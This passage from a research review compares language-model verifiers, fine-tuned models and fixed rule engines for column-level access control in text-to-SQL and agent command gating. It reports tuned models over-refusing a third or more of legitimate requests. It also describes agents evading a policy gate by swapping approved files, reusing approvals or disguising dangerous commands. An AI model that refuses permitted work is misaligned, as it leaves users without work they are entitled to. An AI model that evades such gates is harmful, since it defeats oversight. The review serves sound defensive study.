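Capable models also had much more trouble with LiveSQLBench than with the Spider set. LiveSQLBench databases average 96 columns, compared with 22 in Spider, and its requests include changes to the data. GPT-5 let through about 23% of the forbidden requests and refused about 19% of the legitimate ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 let through about 17% of the forbidden requests but refused about 36% of the legitimate ones. Adding worked examples to the prompt helped one model, Gemma 3 27B, but made hardly any difference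 to GPT-5-mini and made the non-reasoning DeepSeek variant worse.

Rules that limit which rows a user can read may cause a similar problem. Such a rule might let a regional manager read sales figures only for her own region. Fei and colleagues tested rules of this kind on 298 instances from five Spider databases. GPT-5 violated the rules on 2.2% of requests but wrongly refused 9.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly refused 9.9%. The test is small, but it suggests that these models become overcautious when a user is allowed to see only part of a column.

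All the models in the benchmark date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may well do better. Fei and colleagues still want deterministic enforcement outside the model, and don't conclude that a good enough model can handle access control alone.

### When training mostly teaches refusal

Fei and colleagues also fine-tuned two models, with much less encouraging results than Klisura and colleagues got on Spider. They used a memory-saving version of LoRA on Llama3-SQLCoder-8B, a model specialized for writing SQL, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general-purpose model. They took the training data from Spider's training questions and created the roles by the same method as in the benchmark.

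After tuning, violations on Spider fell from 50.4% to 5.6% of requests for SQLCoder and from 36.9% to 4.3% for Qwen. But over-refusals rose from near zero to about 20% of all requests for both models. Since 53% of the Spider requests are legitimate, the tuned models refused more than a third of legitimate requests.

The models therefore gave fewer useful answers. SQLCoder answered 60.5% of legitimate Spider requests correctly and compliantly before training, and 45.2% afterwards. For Qwen, the figure dropped from 68.7% to 49.5%. On the requests they still answered, the models had not become worse at SQL. SQLCoder got about 74% of those right, although this may be partly because it refused the harder ones.

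This seems to contradict Klisura and colleagues, who report that their tuned models balanced safety and usefulness better and also wrote more accurate queries. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of test databases. Spider's official training and development sets have no databases in common, so Fei and colleagues' tuned models faced unfamiliar ones even on Spider. In Klisura and colleagues' study, only BIRD's databases were certain to be unfamiliar, and there the tuned models appear to have refused around 60% of legitimate requests. On new databases, then, the tuned models in both studies refused most of the requests they should have, but also a large share of legitimate ones.

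The studies also used different metrics. Fei and colleagues report refusal recall, which they call Safe-Deny, so their results can be converted to refusal F1. The figures below are approximate because they are based on the forbidden share of each full dataset.

| Tuned model | Test data | False-permit rate | False-denial rate | Refusal F1 | F1 from refusing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLCoder 8B | Spider | 9% | 39% | 0.78 | 0.64 |
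| Qwen2.5 14B | Spider | 7% | 38% | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| SQLCoder 8B | BIRD | 21% | 41% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | BIRD | 13% | 35% | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | LiveSQLBench | 11% | 66% | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The tuned Qwen has the best refusal F1 on LiveSQLBench, even though it refused two thirds of legitimate requests there. On AC-F1, which rewards permits instead, training lowered Qwen's LiveSQLBench score by 2 points. Training did improve both models' AC-F1 on BIRD, by 9 points for SQLCoder and 14 for Qwen.

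The tuned models also differ on Spider when both studies use refusal F1, so the choice of metric doesn't fully explain the gap. The roles may account for some of it. Klisura and colleagues gave every database one role that can read everything, whose requests are easy to permit. Fei and colleagues' DataOperator roles require a model to notice the few columns a role can't read among the many it can. Without those roles, the untuned GPT-4o-mini's violation rate on Spider requests fell from 17.0% to 10.9%, while GPT-5's barely changed. The researchers didn't repeat this test with the tuned models.

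The base models are a less likely explanation. Qwen, a general-purpose model, over-refused about as often as SQLCoder, which might have overcorrected because it had refused essentially nothing before training. The training itself may matter more. Klisura and colleagues used equal numbers of permits and refusals and went through them three times. Fei and colleagues went through their data eight times and don't report its balance. Every refusal in the training data has the same wording, while every query is different, so refusing is probably the easiest response for a model to learn too well. Varying the balance of the data and the length of training on the same databases could test this.

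Fei and colleagues conclude that their tuned models became biased towards refusal and did not learn to reason about permissions in general. They warn that an organisation might have to fine-tune a model separately for each database, and perhaps maintain a different LoRA adapter for each role.

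## The case for fixed rules outside the model

A third position is that no language model should make the final access decision. A model may write the query or propose the action, but a program with fixed rules decides whether it runs. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) cites a 2026 standard from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. The standard requires application logic or a policy engine, never the model, to enforce access decisions for AI agents.

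The case for fixed rules is strongest for database queries, because a short program can compute exactly which permissions a query needs, while a verifier model only estimates them.

### Checking a query with a program

Suppose the company also has a department table with columns for name and location. The clerk may read employee.name, employee.department and department.name, but not department.location. The clerk asks, "Who works in London?", and the generator writes:

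```
SELECT e.name
FROM employee AS e
JOIN department AS d ON e.department = d.name
WHERE d.location = 'London';
```

A checking program handles this in four steps:

1. A parser turns the text of the query into a tree of clauses. Fei and colleagues use SQLGlot, an open-source parser.
2. The program replaces the abbreviations e and d with the tables they stand for. If the query asked for every column with an asterisk, the program would look up the column names in the schema.
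3. It collects every column in the tree, wherever it occurs, together with the operation on it.
4. It compares this list with the permissions of the clerk's role.

| Table and column | Operation | Use in the query | Open to the clerk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| employee.name | SELECT | displayed | yes |
| employee.department | SELECT | join | yes |
| department.name | SELECT | join | yes |
| department.location | SELECT | filter | **no** |

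This is the subset test from Klisura and colleagues' definition of compliance, with the operation added. One permission is missing, so the program denies the query, even though location appears only in the filter. The program would also have denied the query if a permission on either join column had been missing.

Databases can run this test themselves. PostgreSQL would stop the clerk's query with a permission error, and MySQL has a numbered error for the same situation. Other systems hide the restricted values without reporting an error, and Fei and colleagues point out that this is hard to debug. The protection only works if the query runs under the clerk's own role. If the application connects everyone through one account with full rights, the database tests that account's permissions instead, and a separate checker has to test the clerk's.

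### The labels come from the same rules

In both text-to-SQL benchmarks, a program of this kind produced the correct answers used for scoring. Fei and colleagues applied the subset test to each reference query, and Klisura and colleagues used their deterministic policy engine. Such a program would therefore have a refusal F1 of 1 on the reference queries by construction, without calling a model.

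The verifier in Klisura and colleagues' pipeline receives a query and a list of GRANT statements. A program needs little else to test whether the permissions the query requires are a subset of those granted, and the researchers had already written one. The verifier approximates that program, and the pipeline's refusal F1 stayed below 0.9 with every generator. The verifier also did worse on long policies, whereas a subset test works the same way on ten permissions or a thousand.

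The experiment is still useful as a test of whether models can reason about permissions. But an organisation whose policy is a list of grants can use the policy engine instead of the verifier. The study didn't include a run with the policy engine in place of the verifier. Such a run would have shown how much of the shortfall came from the verifier and how much from the generator's queries.

*Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* comes closer to that comparison, using Klisura and colleagues' Spider data. When a model checked its own queries in a second step, between 0.48% and 28.76% of all requests, across models, still ended in a query that broke the policy. With fixed rules, the figure was 0% for all three open models tested, which is unsurprising because the rules block exactly what the study counts as a leak. The range for self-checking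 is more informative because it shows that the protection from a second step depends heavily on which model does the checking.

### A correct check of the wrong query

Even a perfect checker judges only the query it receives, so the generator can still cause errors in both directions.

A false denial occurs when the generator reads a closed column it doesn't need, as in the earlier example of counting employee IDs. A false permit can occur when the generator confuses two columns. Suppose the clerk asks who works in London, and the generator looks for a department named London. The program permits the query because every column in it is open. The clerk gets an empty list, with no indication that the request should have been refused.

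Klisura and colleagues found similar mix-ups in large databases where many names are alike. A model might write user_revenue where the question called for customer_income, and the system would then permit a request it should have refused.

Fei and colleagues counted how often this happens on BIRD. They sorted each model's violations by whether the query used a closed column, a nonexistent column, or only open columns when the model should have refused. A rule check would allow the queries in the last group. The counts below are averages per run of 1,534 requests.

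| Model | Violations | Using only open columns | Share a rule check would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic-R1-7B | 998 | 402 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 861 | 337 | 39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, non-reasoning | 765 | 269 | 35% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 512 | 481 | 94% |
| GPT-5-mini | 194 | 126 | 65% |

For GPT-5-mini, a flawless checker would remove only about a third of what the benchmark counts as violations. The remaining queries read only data that the role is allowed to read, so they pose little risk to the data's owner. They may be a bigger problem for the user, because many of them answer a different question from the one asked.

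Some violations still return the correct result. Gemma 3 27B had 155 of these per run, but only 31 of all its violations involved a closed or non-existent column. So at least 124 times per run, it got the correct result using only open columns, although the request was labelled "deny". Some of these matches may be coincidences, as when the model's query and the reference query both return nothing. In other cases the label is probably too strict, because it depends on one reference query and a permitted alternative existed.

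Fixed rules can also act before the generator, by leaving closed columns out of the schema in its prompt. When Fei and colleagues also tried this, violations by the non-reasoning DeepSeek variant fell from 49.9% to 40.1% of requests, but those by GPT-5-mini rose from 12.7% to 26.8%. GPT-5-mini more often guessed the names of real columns left out of the prompt, and more often answered from open columns when it should have refused. Perhaps it refused less because the prompt no longer showed that the requested data existed and were closed.

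### When a block leaves the user without an answer

Fei and colleagues agree that the database should make the final access decision. They reply that blocking a query keeps the data safe but doesn't finish the user's task.

In one example, a sales analyst asks which departments have the highest average sales revenue per employee. The analyst is allowed to read the sales table but not employee identifiers or departments. The generator writes a query that joins the sales table to the employee data, and the database rejects it. The software has neither produced a permitted query nor refused the request, so someone has to retry or step in.

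An application can easily fix part of this by turning the database's error into a refusal message. It is harder to tell whether another query could have answered the question, for instance if the sales table also recorded departments, and the subset test can't determine this.

One remedy is to send the rejected query back to the model and ask for another. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* tested up to three retries on its own version of Spider. With Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, retries eliminated leaks, but almost entirely by turning them into refusals. When the policy forbade the natural query, the system returned a compliant one only 1.14% of the time.

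The paper's own method, PCC-SQL, applies the rules while the model writes the query. The policy places each column in one of four classes: open, hidden, usable only in conditions, or usable only inside an aggregate such as an average. Whenever the next word must be a column name, the software works out from the unfinished query how the column will be used. It then sets the model's score for every disallowed column to minus infinity, so the model can choose only from the rest. If no column remains, the system refuses.

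With the same Qwen model, PCC-SQL raised the success rate from 1.14% to about 75%. But a compliant query counts as a success if it runs, even if it doesn't answer the question, so a model that can't write "salary" might average something else and still succeed. The researchers checked correctness only for requests whose natural query was permitted. On those, this model got 48.2% right on their Spider set and 18.2% on BIRD, and the two smaller models scored 5 to 18 points below ordinary prompting. PCC-SQL also needs access to a model's internal scores, so the researchers couldn't apply it to the commercial models in their study. Its guarantee covers only the supported part of SQL and applies to one query at a time, so it doesn't stop a user from combining several permitted answers.

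### Permissions that nobody has written down

Another objection is that many organisations don't have their rules in a form that a rule engine can use. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a bookstore application whose policy someone has to piece together from four places in its files. The documentation lets publishers view their own books but doesn't define "own". The schema gives each book an owner, and the code sets that owner to the publisher's username. A comment adds that a publisher called Dante may also view one book owned by William.

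Written rules can be faulty too. Mostofa and colleagues collected 228 public software projects that use one of the policy languages Cedar, OpenFGA or Rego. Depending on the language, 40.6% to 55.7% of the projects' own policies failed the official validation tool. AI agents can make this problem worse, since the only record of a permission may be something the user said earlier in the conversation.

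In *LLMAC*, Zisad and Hasan (2026) argue that a trained model can replace the rules. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on access decisions for a homework management system and report 98.5% accuracy, compared with 14.5% for role-based rules and 58.5% for rules based on attributes of the user and the resource. One of their policies lets a student review homework only if its author has submitted it, the student did not write it and has not already reviewed it, it has fewer than three reviews, and nobody has graded it.

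A program can test every one of these intricate conditions. The researchers used one to compute the correct decisions for their 10,000 invented records by evaluating the policies, so a rule engine with the same policies would score 100%. The rules in the comparison must have been far cruder, since they scored 14.5% on yes-or-no decisions, much worse than tossing a coin.

The study therefore shows that a model can learn written policies. Handling cases that no policy covers is a different problem. In those cases, a program can only apply a default, such as refusing. A model can guess what the organisation would want, but there may be no agreed answer to check the guess against.

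### Models that write rules for an engine

Several recent systems use a model to write the policy and a rule engine to apply it. The model writes the policy before any user makes a request, so people can test and correct it first. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) describes a system that finds the access rules in ordinary text, extracts who may do what to which resource, and turns the result into Rego code. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) counts such code as correct only if it compiles, passes a style and error checker, and makes the right decisions both on requests it should permit and on requests it should refuse.

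In Mostofa and colleagues' system, Reparo, one model writes a policy from a project's code, comments and documentation, then repairs it until the validation tool accepts it. A different model uses the same material to write test requests, each with an expected decision. The policy engine then runs the tests.

| Policy language | Projects | Share of decisions that matched the tests |
|---|---|---|
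| OpenFGA | 75 | 98.2–99.6% |
| Cedar | 53 | 82.0–86.5% |
| Rego | 100 | 76.3–80.2% |

After repair, at least 99% of the policies were valid in every language, so the remaining problem is what they permit and refuse. For Rego, at least a fifth of the decisions didn't match. Faulty tests explain only some of these mismatches, since a manual review of 390 test cases found 91.5–96.9% of them correct. The match rates could be too high because both models work from the same material and can misread it in the same way, as Mostofa and colleagues acknowledge. A match rate also combines false permits with false denials.

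An error in a written policy affects every request that meets the faulty rule, but it stays in one place where someone can find and fix it, whereas a verifier model's errors are spread over individual requests. Written policies have this advantage only if people find the errors, which is hard. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports that the developers of an earlier system, Text2NGAC, planted errors in correct policies, and their five tests caught only 9.2% of them. The paper's own approach gives the model less room for error by having it fill in a small fixed template, which a compiler without a language model turns into the policy.

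### Fixed rules for an agent's actions

SQL suits fixed rules because its grammar shows which columns a query reads. An agent that runs commands on a computer is harder to control, since it can refer to the same file in many ways. Jing's study tests fixed rules in this setting, using an architecture with four roles:

- A planner proposes an action.
- A policy gate with 17 rules allows it, denies it or asks a human.
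- An executor runs only what the gate has approved.
- An auditor reviews the log.

The agent can't modify the gate, its policy or the log. It can submit an action as command text or as a structured record with an operation from a fixed list, full file paths and typed arguments. With a structured record, the gate doesn't have to interpret command syntax. Each approval covers the exact bytes of the file that will run and works only once. Jing added both restrictions after tests in which an agent could get approval for one file and swap in another, or reuse an old approval.

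The benchmark has 313 cases, including 54 legitimate tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations and 117 usable attacks that disguise a dangerous command. Jing reports the rates below. The false-permit percentages match a denominator of 74.

| Set-up | False denials | False permits | Disguised attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0% | 100% | 98.3% |
| Rules on command text | 0% | 31.1% | 43.6% |
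| Full architecture | 0% | 29.7% | 30.8% |
| Full architecture with sandbox | 11.1% | 23.0% | 7.7% |

The sandbox is an operating system feature that restricts where the agent can write. It accounts for the whole drop from 30.8% to 7.7%, since nothing else changes between those two rows. Rules that match text miss many disguised actions, so a fixed rule is only as reliable as its method for identifying actions.

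The sandbox also caused all the false denials. The first count was 11 of the 54 legitimate tasks, or 20.4%, but five of those were read-only operations that Jing's simulation had treated as writes. In the other six, the gate and the sandbox had different rules for where the agent could write, so the sandbox blocked tasks that the gate had approved.

The gate's own false-denial rate of zero calls for some caution because Jing counts "ask a human" as permission, on the assumption that an agent might approve its own request. This raises the false-permit rate wherever a human would have said no. It may also hide interruptions to legitimate work, since a task that waits for approval counts as completed.

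Jing also gave three language models a prompt that required approval before any dangerous action. The models let through 89.8% to 100% of 59 disguised attacks, and at most one of 30 legitimate tasks did not go ahead. Even at the setting meant to make answers repeatable, all five runs agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model.

Jing warns against comparing the models' failure rates directly with the architecture's. The models were tested on a smaller sample, and their results are majority votes over five runs, while the gate decided each case once. The sandbox results come from a simulation. When Jing ran attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 with a clear outcome succeeded. That rate of 7.6% is close to the simulated 7.7%, but the simulation had predicted none of those five successes. The models also had only a general instruction to require approval, so their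 failure rates may not apply to a verifier that checks each action against a detailed policy.

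## Whether checking raises refusal precision or refusal recall

An organisation without machine-readable rules may still use a model as the verifier. Klisura and colleagues conclude that this "improves refusal precision and lowers false permits". The second part is a claim about refusal recall. Their main results table lists precision and recall separately, and it supports the claim about recall better than the claim about precision.

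### Sixteen comparisons

In the tables below, which include the runs with worked examples (few-shot), bold marks a pipeline score that is lower than the single-step score.

**Spider**

| Model and prompt | Precision, single-step | Precision, pipeline | Recall, single-step | Recall, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, zero-shot | 0.912 | **0.893** | 0.708 | 0.862 |
| GPT-4o-mini, few-shot | 0.836 | **0.703** | 0.828 | 0.864 |
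| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, zero-shot | 0.759 | 0.898 | 0.919 | **0.868** |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, few-shot | 0.941 | **0.850** | 0.579 | 0.678 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, zero-shot | 0.935 | **0.866** | 0.577 | 0.876 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, few-shot | 0.996 | **0.876** | 0.568 | 0.627 |
| Mistral 7B, zero-shot | 0.642 | 0.909 | 0.561 | 0.842 |
| Mistral 7B, few-shot | 0.225 | 0.695 | 0.597 | 0.740 |

**BIRD**

| Model and prompt | Precision, single-step | Precision, pipeline | Recall, single-step | Recall, pipeline |
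|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, zero-shot | 0.649 | 0.775 | 0.762 | 0.947 |
| GPT-4o-mini, few-shot | 0.842 | 0.855 | 0.726 | **0.623** |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, zero-shot | 0.636 | 0.773 | 0.936 | 0.948 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, few-shot | 0.520 | 0.679 | 0.846 | **0.733** |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, zero-shot | 0.511 | 0.766 | 0.830 | 0.927 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, few-shot | 0.530 | 0.698 | 0.830 | 0.845 |
| Mistral 7B, zero-shot | 0.502 | 0.769 | 0.613 | 0.869 |
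| Mistral 7B, few-shot | 0.492 | 0.863 | 0.445 | 0.597 |

Klisura and colleagues don't count the rises and falls. The count below is an independent tally of their scores.

| Score | Rose on Spider | Rose on BIRD | Rose overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal precision | 3 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 11 of 16 |
| Refusal recall | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 13 of 16 |
| Refusal F1 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 14 of 16 |

On Spider, the pipeline's refusals were usually less precise than the single-step design's, so the claim that checking raises refusal precision holds only on BIRD. F1 fell in two runs, both few-shot runs of GPT-4o-mini.

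GPT-4o-mini's zero-shot rows are again the fairest comparison. On Spider, its precision fell from 0.912 to 0.893 and its false-permit rate fell from 29% to 14%, so the gain in F1 came entirely from recall. On BIRD, precision and recall both improved, and the false-permit rate fell from 24% to 5%.

Klisura and colleagues may be using "precision" loosely. When they discuss long policies, they treat a lower F1 as a sign that models have become "less precise" at refusing. If "refusal precision" means the general quality of refusals, 14 of the 16 comparisons support their claim. In its technical sense, the term means the share of refusals that are correct, and on Spider the pipeline mostly does not raise that share.

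The count is a rough guide at best, because the 16 comparisons share their questions and apparently their verifier, so they aren't independent. The paper also gives no margins of error, and four of the 32 changes in precision and recall are smaller than 0.02.

Mistral's few-shot result on Spider is also odd. With a precision of 0.225 and a recall of 0.597, the single-step model must have made about two wrong refusals for every forbidden request in the test set. Either at least two thirds of the requests were legitimate, or the row contains an error. If the legitimate share is that high, estimates that assume an even split between legitimate and forbidden requests overstate the false-denial rates in these Spider runs by a factor of two or more.

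### What each arrangement can change

Some of these results follow from simple algebra. If a first model makes A correct refusals and B wrong ones, its refusal precision is A / (A + B).

A verifier that re-examines permits can add refusals but can't withdraw any. If it adds *a* correct refusals and *b* wrong ones, precision becomes

**(A + a) / (A + B + a + b).**

If the checker can add refusals but not overturn them, the pipeline's refusal precision is the average of the precision of the original refusals and that of the added ones, weighted by the number of each. Precision rises only if the added refusals are right more often than the original ones. Recall can't fall, because every forbidden request that the first model refused stays refused.

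A verifier that checks only refusals can only withdraw them. Recall can't rise, because the verifier never receives the forbidden requests that the first model permitted. Precision rises if the withdrawn refusals were correct less often than the first model's refusals overall.

A verifier that makes the decision alone, as in Klisura and colleagues' pipeline, can raise or lower either refusal precision or refusal recall. Refusal recall fell in three of their comparisons, which could not have happened if the verifier had only rechecked requests that the single-step model had permitted.

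In an invented set of 1,000 requests, the policy forbids 400. The first model refuses 300 requests, 270 of them correctly. A check on permits adds 120 refusals, 90 of them correct. A check on denials withdraws 25 refusals, 20 of which had blocked legitimate requests. The last row shows a verifier that decides alone and happens to make all of these changes.

| Arrangement | Refusals | Correct refusals | Precision | Recall | F1 |
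|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model only | 300 | 270 | 0.900 | 0.675 | 0.771 |
| With a check on permits | 420 | 360 | 0.857 | 0.900 | 0.878 |
| With a check on denials | 275 | 265 | 0.964 | 0.6625 | 0.785 |
| Verifier decides alone | 395 | 355 | 0.899 | 0.8875 | 0.893 |

The check on permits lowers precision because only 75% of the refusals it adds are correct, compared with 90% of the first model's. F1 still rises by more than 0.1. F1 is twice the number of correct refusals, divided by the number of refusals plus the number of forbidden requests, so added refusals raise F1 whenever the share that is correct exceeds half the current F1. Here that threshold is 0.386. A verifier can therefore add many mistaken refusals and still raise F1, so a higher F1 is weak evidence of higher precision.

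### How accurate a check has to be

The check on permits in this example is quite good. The first model permitted 700 requests, of which 130 were forbidden and 570 were legitimate. The verifier caught 90 of the forbidden ones (69%) and wrongly refused 30 of the legitimate ones (5%). Refusal precision fell anyway because the verifier checked many more legitimate requests than forbidden ones. To catch those 90 without lowering precision, it could have wrongly refused at most 10 legitimate requests.

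The general condition depends on four rates. The first model refuses a share *R* of forbidden requests and a share *f* of legitimate ones. Among the requests it permits, the verifier refuses a share *h* of the forbidden ones and a share *g* of the legitimate ones.

1. For the first model, the ratio of correct to wrong refusals is sR / ((1 − s)f), where s is the forbidden share.
2. For the verifier's added refusals, the ratio is s(1 − R)h / ((1 − s)(1 − f)g).
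3. Precision rises if the added refusals have the higher ratio. The forbidden share cancels out, which leaves:

**h / g > [R / (1 − R)] × [(1 − f) / f]**

In the example, R is 0.675 and *f* is 0.05, so the right-hand side is about 39. Among the requests that reach it, the verifier would have to refuse forbidden ones about 39 times as often as legitimate ones, but it refuses them about 13 times as often.

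This threshold rises steeply as the first model improves. The single-step error rates that Fei and colleagues measured on their Spider set give a threshold of roughly 7 for GPT-4o-mini and roughly 400 for GPT-5. A verifier that caught half of the forbidden requests GPT-5 had let through would lower precision if it wrongly refused more than about one in 800 of the legitimate requests GPT-5 had permitted. Such a verifier might still be worth having because it raises recall, but an organisation that adds one to a strong first model should expect a larger share of its refusals to be wrong.

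A check on denials can raise precision much more easily, because it only has to be more likely to withdraw a wrong refusal than a right one. In the example, it withdraws 67% of the wrong refusals and 2% of the right ones. Even a mediocre verifier should improve precision somewhat, although every correct refusal it withdraws becomes a false permit. Experiments with coding agents have tested checks on denials.

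For a check on permits, *h* is likely to be lower than the verifier's usual detection rate, because the verifier receives only those forbidden requests that another model has already wrongly permitted. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out the consequences for a chain of checks on language-model outputs in general. An output passes only if every check accepts it, and some errors are harder to detect than others.

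In Han's main numerical example, the first check catches 70% of errors. If the checks failed independently, the second would catch 70% of the remaining errors. With a correlation of 0.3 between their verdicts, Han's figures imply that it catches only about 49% of them, because the first check has already removed the errors that are easy to detect. If half the outputs are correct initially, 4.7% of those that pass five checks are still wrong, compared with 0.24% if the checks were independent. These results come from calculations and simulations, and Han did not measure the correlation in a real system. The effect would be strongest where the first model and the verifier have the same blind spots.

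Han measures success by the share of accepted outputs that are correct. For access decisions, that is the precision of permits. It can rise while the precision of refusals falls, so a claim that checking "improves precision" may be true of only one of them. In the invented set, the check on permits raises the share of permitted requests that are legitimate from 81% to 93% but lowers refusal precision from 90.0% to 85.7%.

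Adding checks doesn't always raise the precision of permits. Han shows that another check helps only if it accepts correct outputs at a higher rate than the errors that passed the earlier checks. If few correct outputs are safe from rejection, a long chain of checks can start to remove correct outputs faster than errors. Han also treats a wrongly rejected output mainly as lost time, since the software can generate another, but a user whose legitimate request is refused may not get a second attempt.

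### Why the two datasets differ

Klisura and colleagues' zero-shot pipeline reaches similar precision with every generator, 0.866 to 0.909 on Spider and 0.766 to 0.775 on BIRD, because the verifier alone determines the access decision. Whether the pipeline improves on a single-step model's precision therefore depends mostly on how precise that model already was.

On Spider, GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA started above the pipeline's range without worked examples and their refusal precision fell, while DeepSeek and Mistral started below it and improved. Both the pipeline and the single-step models were less precise on BIRD than on Spider, but the verifier's precision of about 0.77 was still higher than that of all four models, which started between 0.502 and 0.649.

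Precision rose in all ten of the 16 comparisons where single-step precision was below 0.8. In the other six, it fell five times and rose once, by 0.013. In the most extreme case, few-shot LLaMA on Spider missed 43% of forbidden requests, but 99.6% of its refusals were correct, so almost any verifier that refused more often would have lowered its precision. A check is likely to raise precision when the first model often refuses wrongly and to lower it when the first model refuses only in clear cases.

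Policy length has a similar effect within BIRD. Klisura and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini in a few-shot single-step design with GPT-4o-mini as both generator and verifier in a zero-shot pipeline:

| BIRD policies | Precision, single-step | Precision, pipeline | Recall, single-step | Recall, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.723 | 0.863 | 0.918 | 0.950 |
| Medium | 0.596 | 0.675 | 0.882 | 0.943 |
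| Long | 0.582 | 0.534 | 0.687 | 0.974 |

Recall improved at every policy length, but the pipeline's advantage in precision shrank and then reversed as policies got longer. On long policies, the verifier seems to have refused nearly every request it should have, but also many legitimate ones. However, the same table gives the pipeline a false-permit rate of 33% on long policies, while a recall of 0.974 implies a rate below 3%. At least one of the two figures must be wrong or use a different definition.

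Klisura and colleagues also tried a two-step design on OrgAccess, a benchmark of requests within invented organisations. GPT-4o-mini had to classify each request as fully allowed, partly allowed or rejected. They found that the two-step design defaulted to rejection less often. Its F1 for rejections rose from 0.541 to 0.583 on easy requests and from 0.546 to 0.622 on hard ones, but fell from 0.644 to 0.618 on medium ones. They don't report precision or recall for this test, so we can't tell which of the two changed.

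### What worked examples do to the scores

Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the pipeline's F1 by 0.075 to 0.157 with all four generators on both datasets. In the single-step design, the examples raised F1 for GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA on both datasets and lowered it for DeepSeek and Mistral.

With GPT-4o-mini, the few-shot pipeline did worse than the few-shot single-step model on both Spider and BIRD, but for different reasons. On Spider, the pipeline caught slightly more forbidden requests, but its precision was 0.133 lower. On BIRD, its precision was almost the same, but its recall was 0.103 lower. So worked examples didn't make the verifier consistently stricter or more lenient.

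Examples could also change the single-step baseline against which the pipeline was compared. On Spider, they made DeepSeek refuse less often, which raised its single-step precision from 0.759 to 0.941 and cut its recall from 0.919 to 0.579. Compared with this new baseline, the pipeline lowered DeepSeek's precision and raised its recall, whereas without examples it had done the opposite.

The paper doesn't show the worked examples or state whether the generator, the verifier or both received them. On Spider, the pipeline's execution accuracy rose with examples for every generator except DeepSeek, so with the other three the pipeline produced better SQL but worse access decisions. The decisions may have worsened because the verifier also saw the examples and imitated their verdicts instead of checking the policy, but the study didn't test this.

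The ratio of permits to refusals among the examples could also matter. Fei and colleagues controlled for this in the LiveSQLBench tests described earlier by adding examples in pairs, one permitted and one forbidden, and the results were still mixed.

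## Whether the gain comes from checking or from a stronger checker

Klisura and colleagues report that explicit verification helps "across multiple model families", meaning models from several developers. This would be strong evidence for checking itself if each model had checked its own queries, but in the main results GPT-4o-mini apparently checked the queries of all four models.

The runs with other verifiers support this. LLaMA 3.1 gets a refusal F1 of 0.656 on Spider when it checks itself, compared with 0.871 in the main table, so another model must have done the checking for the main-table result.

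### Four generators, one verifier

With the verifier fixed, the choice of generator hardly affects refusals. Moving from the single-step design to the pipeline shrinks the gap between the best and worst zero-shot F1 from 0.233 to 0.012 on Spider and from 0.205 to 0.036 on BIRD. *Variation in Verification* (2025) similarly found that weak generators came close to strong ones in general problem-solving once the same verifier filtered their answers.

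Errors in the generated SQL make little difference to the access decisions. On Spider, Mistral's queries for correctly permitted requests were right only 23% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4o-mini, yet their pipelines have F1 scores of 0.874 and 0.877. The access decision depends only on which columns a query reads, and an incorrect query can read the same columns as a correct one.

Part of the gains in the main table therefore comes from letting a different model decide. This part is the difference between the generator's single-step score and GPT-4o-mini's. The rest comes from the change of design, which is the difference between GPT-4o-mini's single-step score and the pipeline's.

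| Generator | Dataset | Total gain in F1 | From a different decision-maker | From the pipeline design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Spider | 0.051 | −0.035 | 0.086 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | Spider | 0.158 | 0.084 | 0.074 |
| Mistral 7B | Spider | 0.275 | 0.198 | 0.077 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | BIRD | 0.094 | −0.056 | 0.150 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | BIRD | 0.206 | 0.068 | 0.138 |
| Mistral 7B | BIRD | 0.264 | 0.149 | 0.115 |

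Nearly three quarters of Mistral's gain on Spider comes from replacing Mistral with GPT-4o-mini as the decision-maker. The generate-then-verify design itself adds about 0.08 on Spider and 0.12 to 0.15 on BIRD, about as much as when GPT-4o-mini checks its own queries. GPT-4o-mini is the verifier in all of these results, so they can't show whether the design would help with a different verifier.

### Swapping the verifier

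Klisura and colleagues tested this by using each of the other models as the verifier. The table shows zero-shot refusal F1, with bold marking models that check their own queries. The GPT-4o-mini column comes from the main results.

| Generator | Single-step | GPT-4o-mini verifies | DeepSeek verifies | LLaMA verifies | Mistral verifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Spider* | | | | | |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.797 | **0.877** | 0.852 | 0.675 | 0.671 |
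| DeepSeek | 0.832 | 0.883 | **0.849** | 0.690 | 0.661 |
| LLaMA | 0.713 | 0.871 | 0.846 | **0.656** | 0.663 |
| Mistral | 0.599 | 0.874 | 0.817 | 0.690 | **0.661** |
| *BIRD* | | | | | |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.701 | **0.852** | 0.854 | 0.650 | 0.659 |
| DeepSeek | 0.757 | 0.851 | **0.850** | 0.638 | 0.655 |
| LLaMA | 0.633 | 0.839 | 0.840 | **0.671** | 0.648 |
| Mistral | 0.552 | 0.816 | 0.812 | 0.648 | **0.654** |

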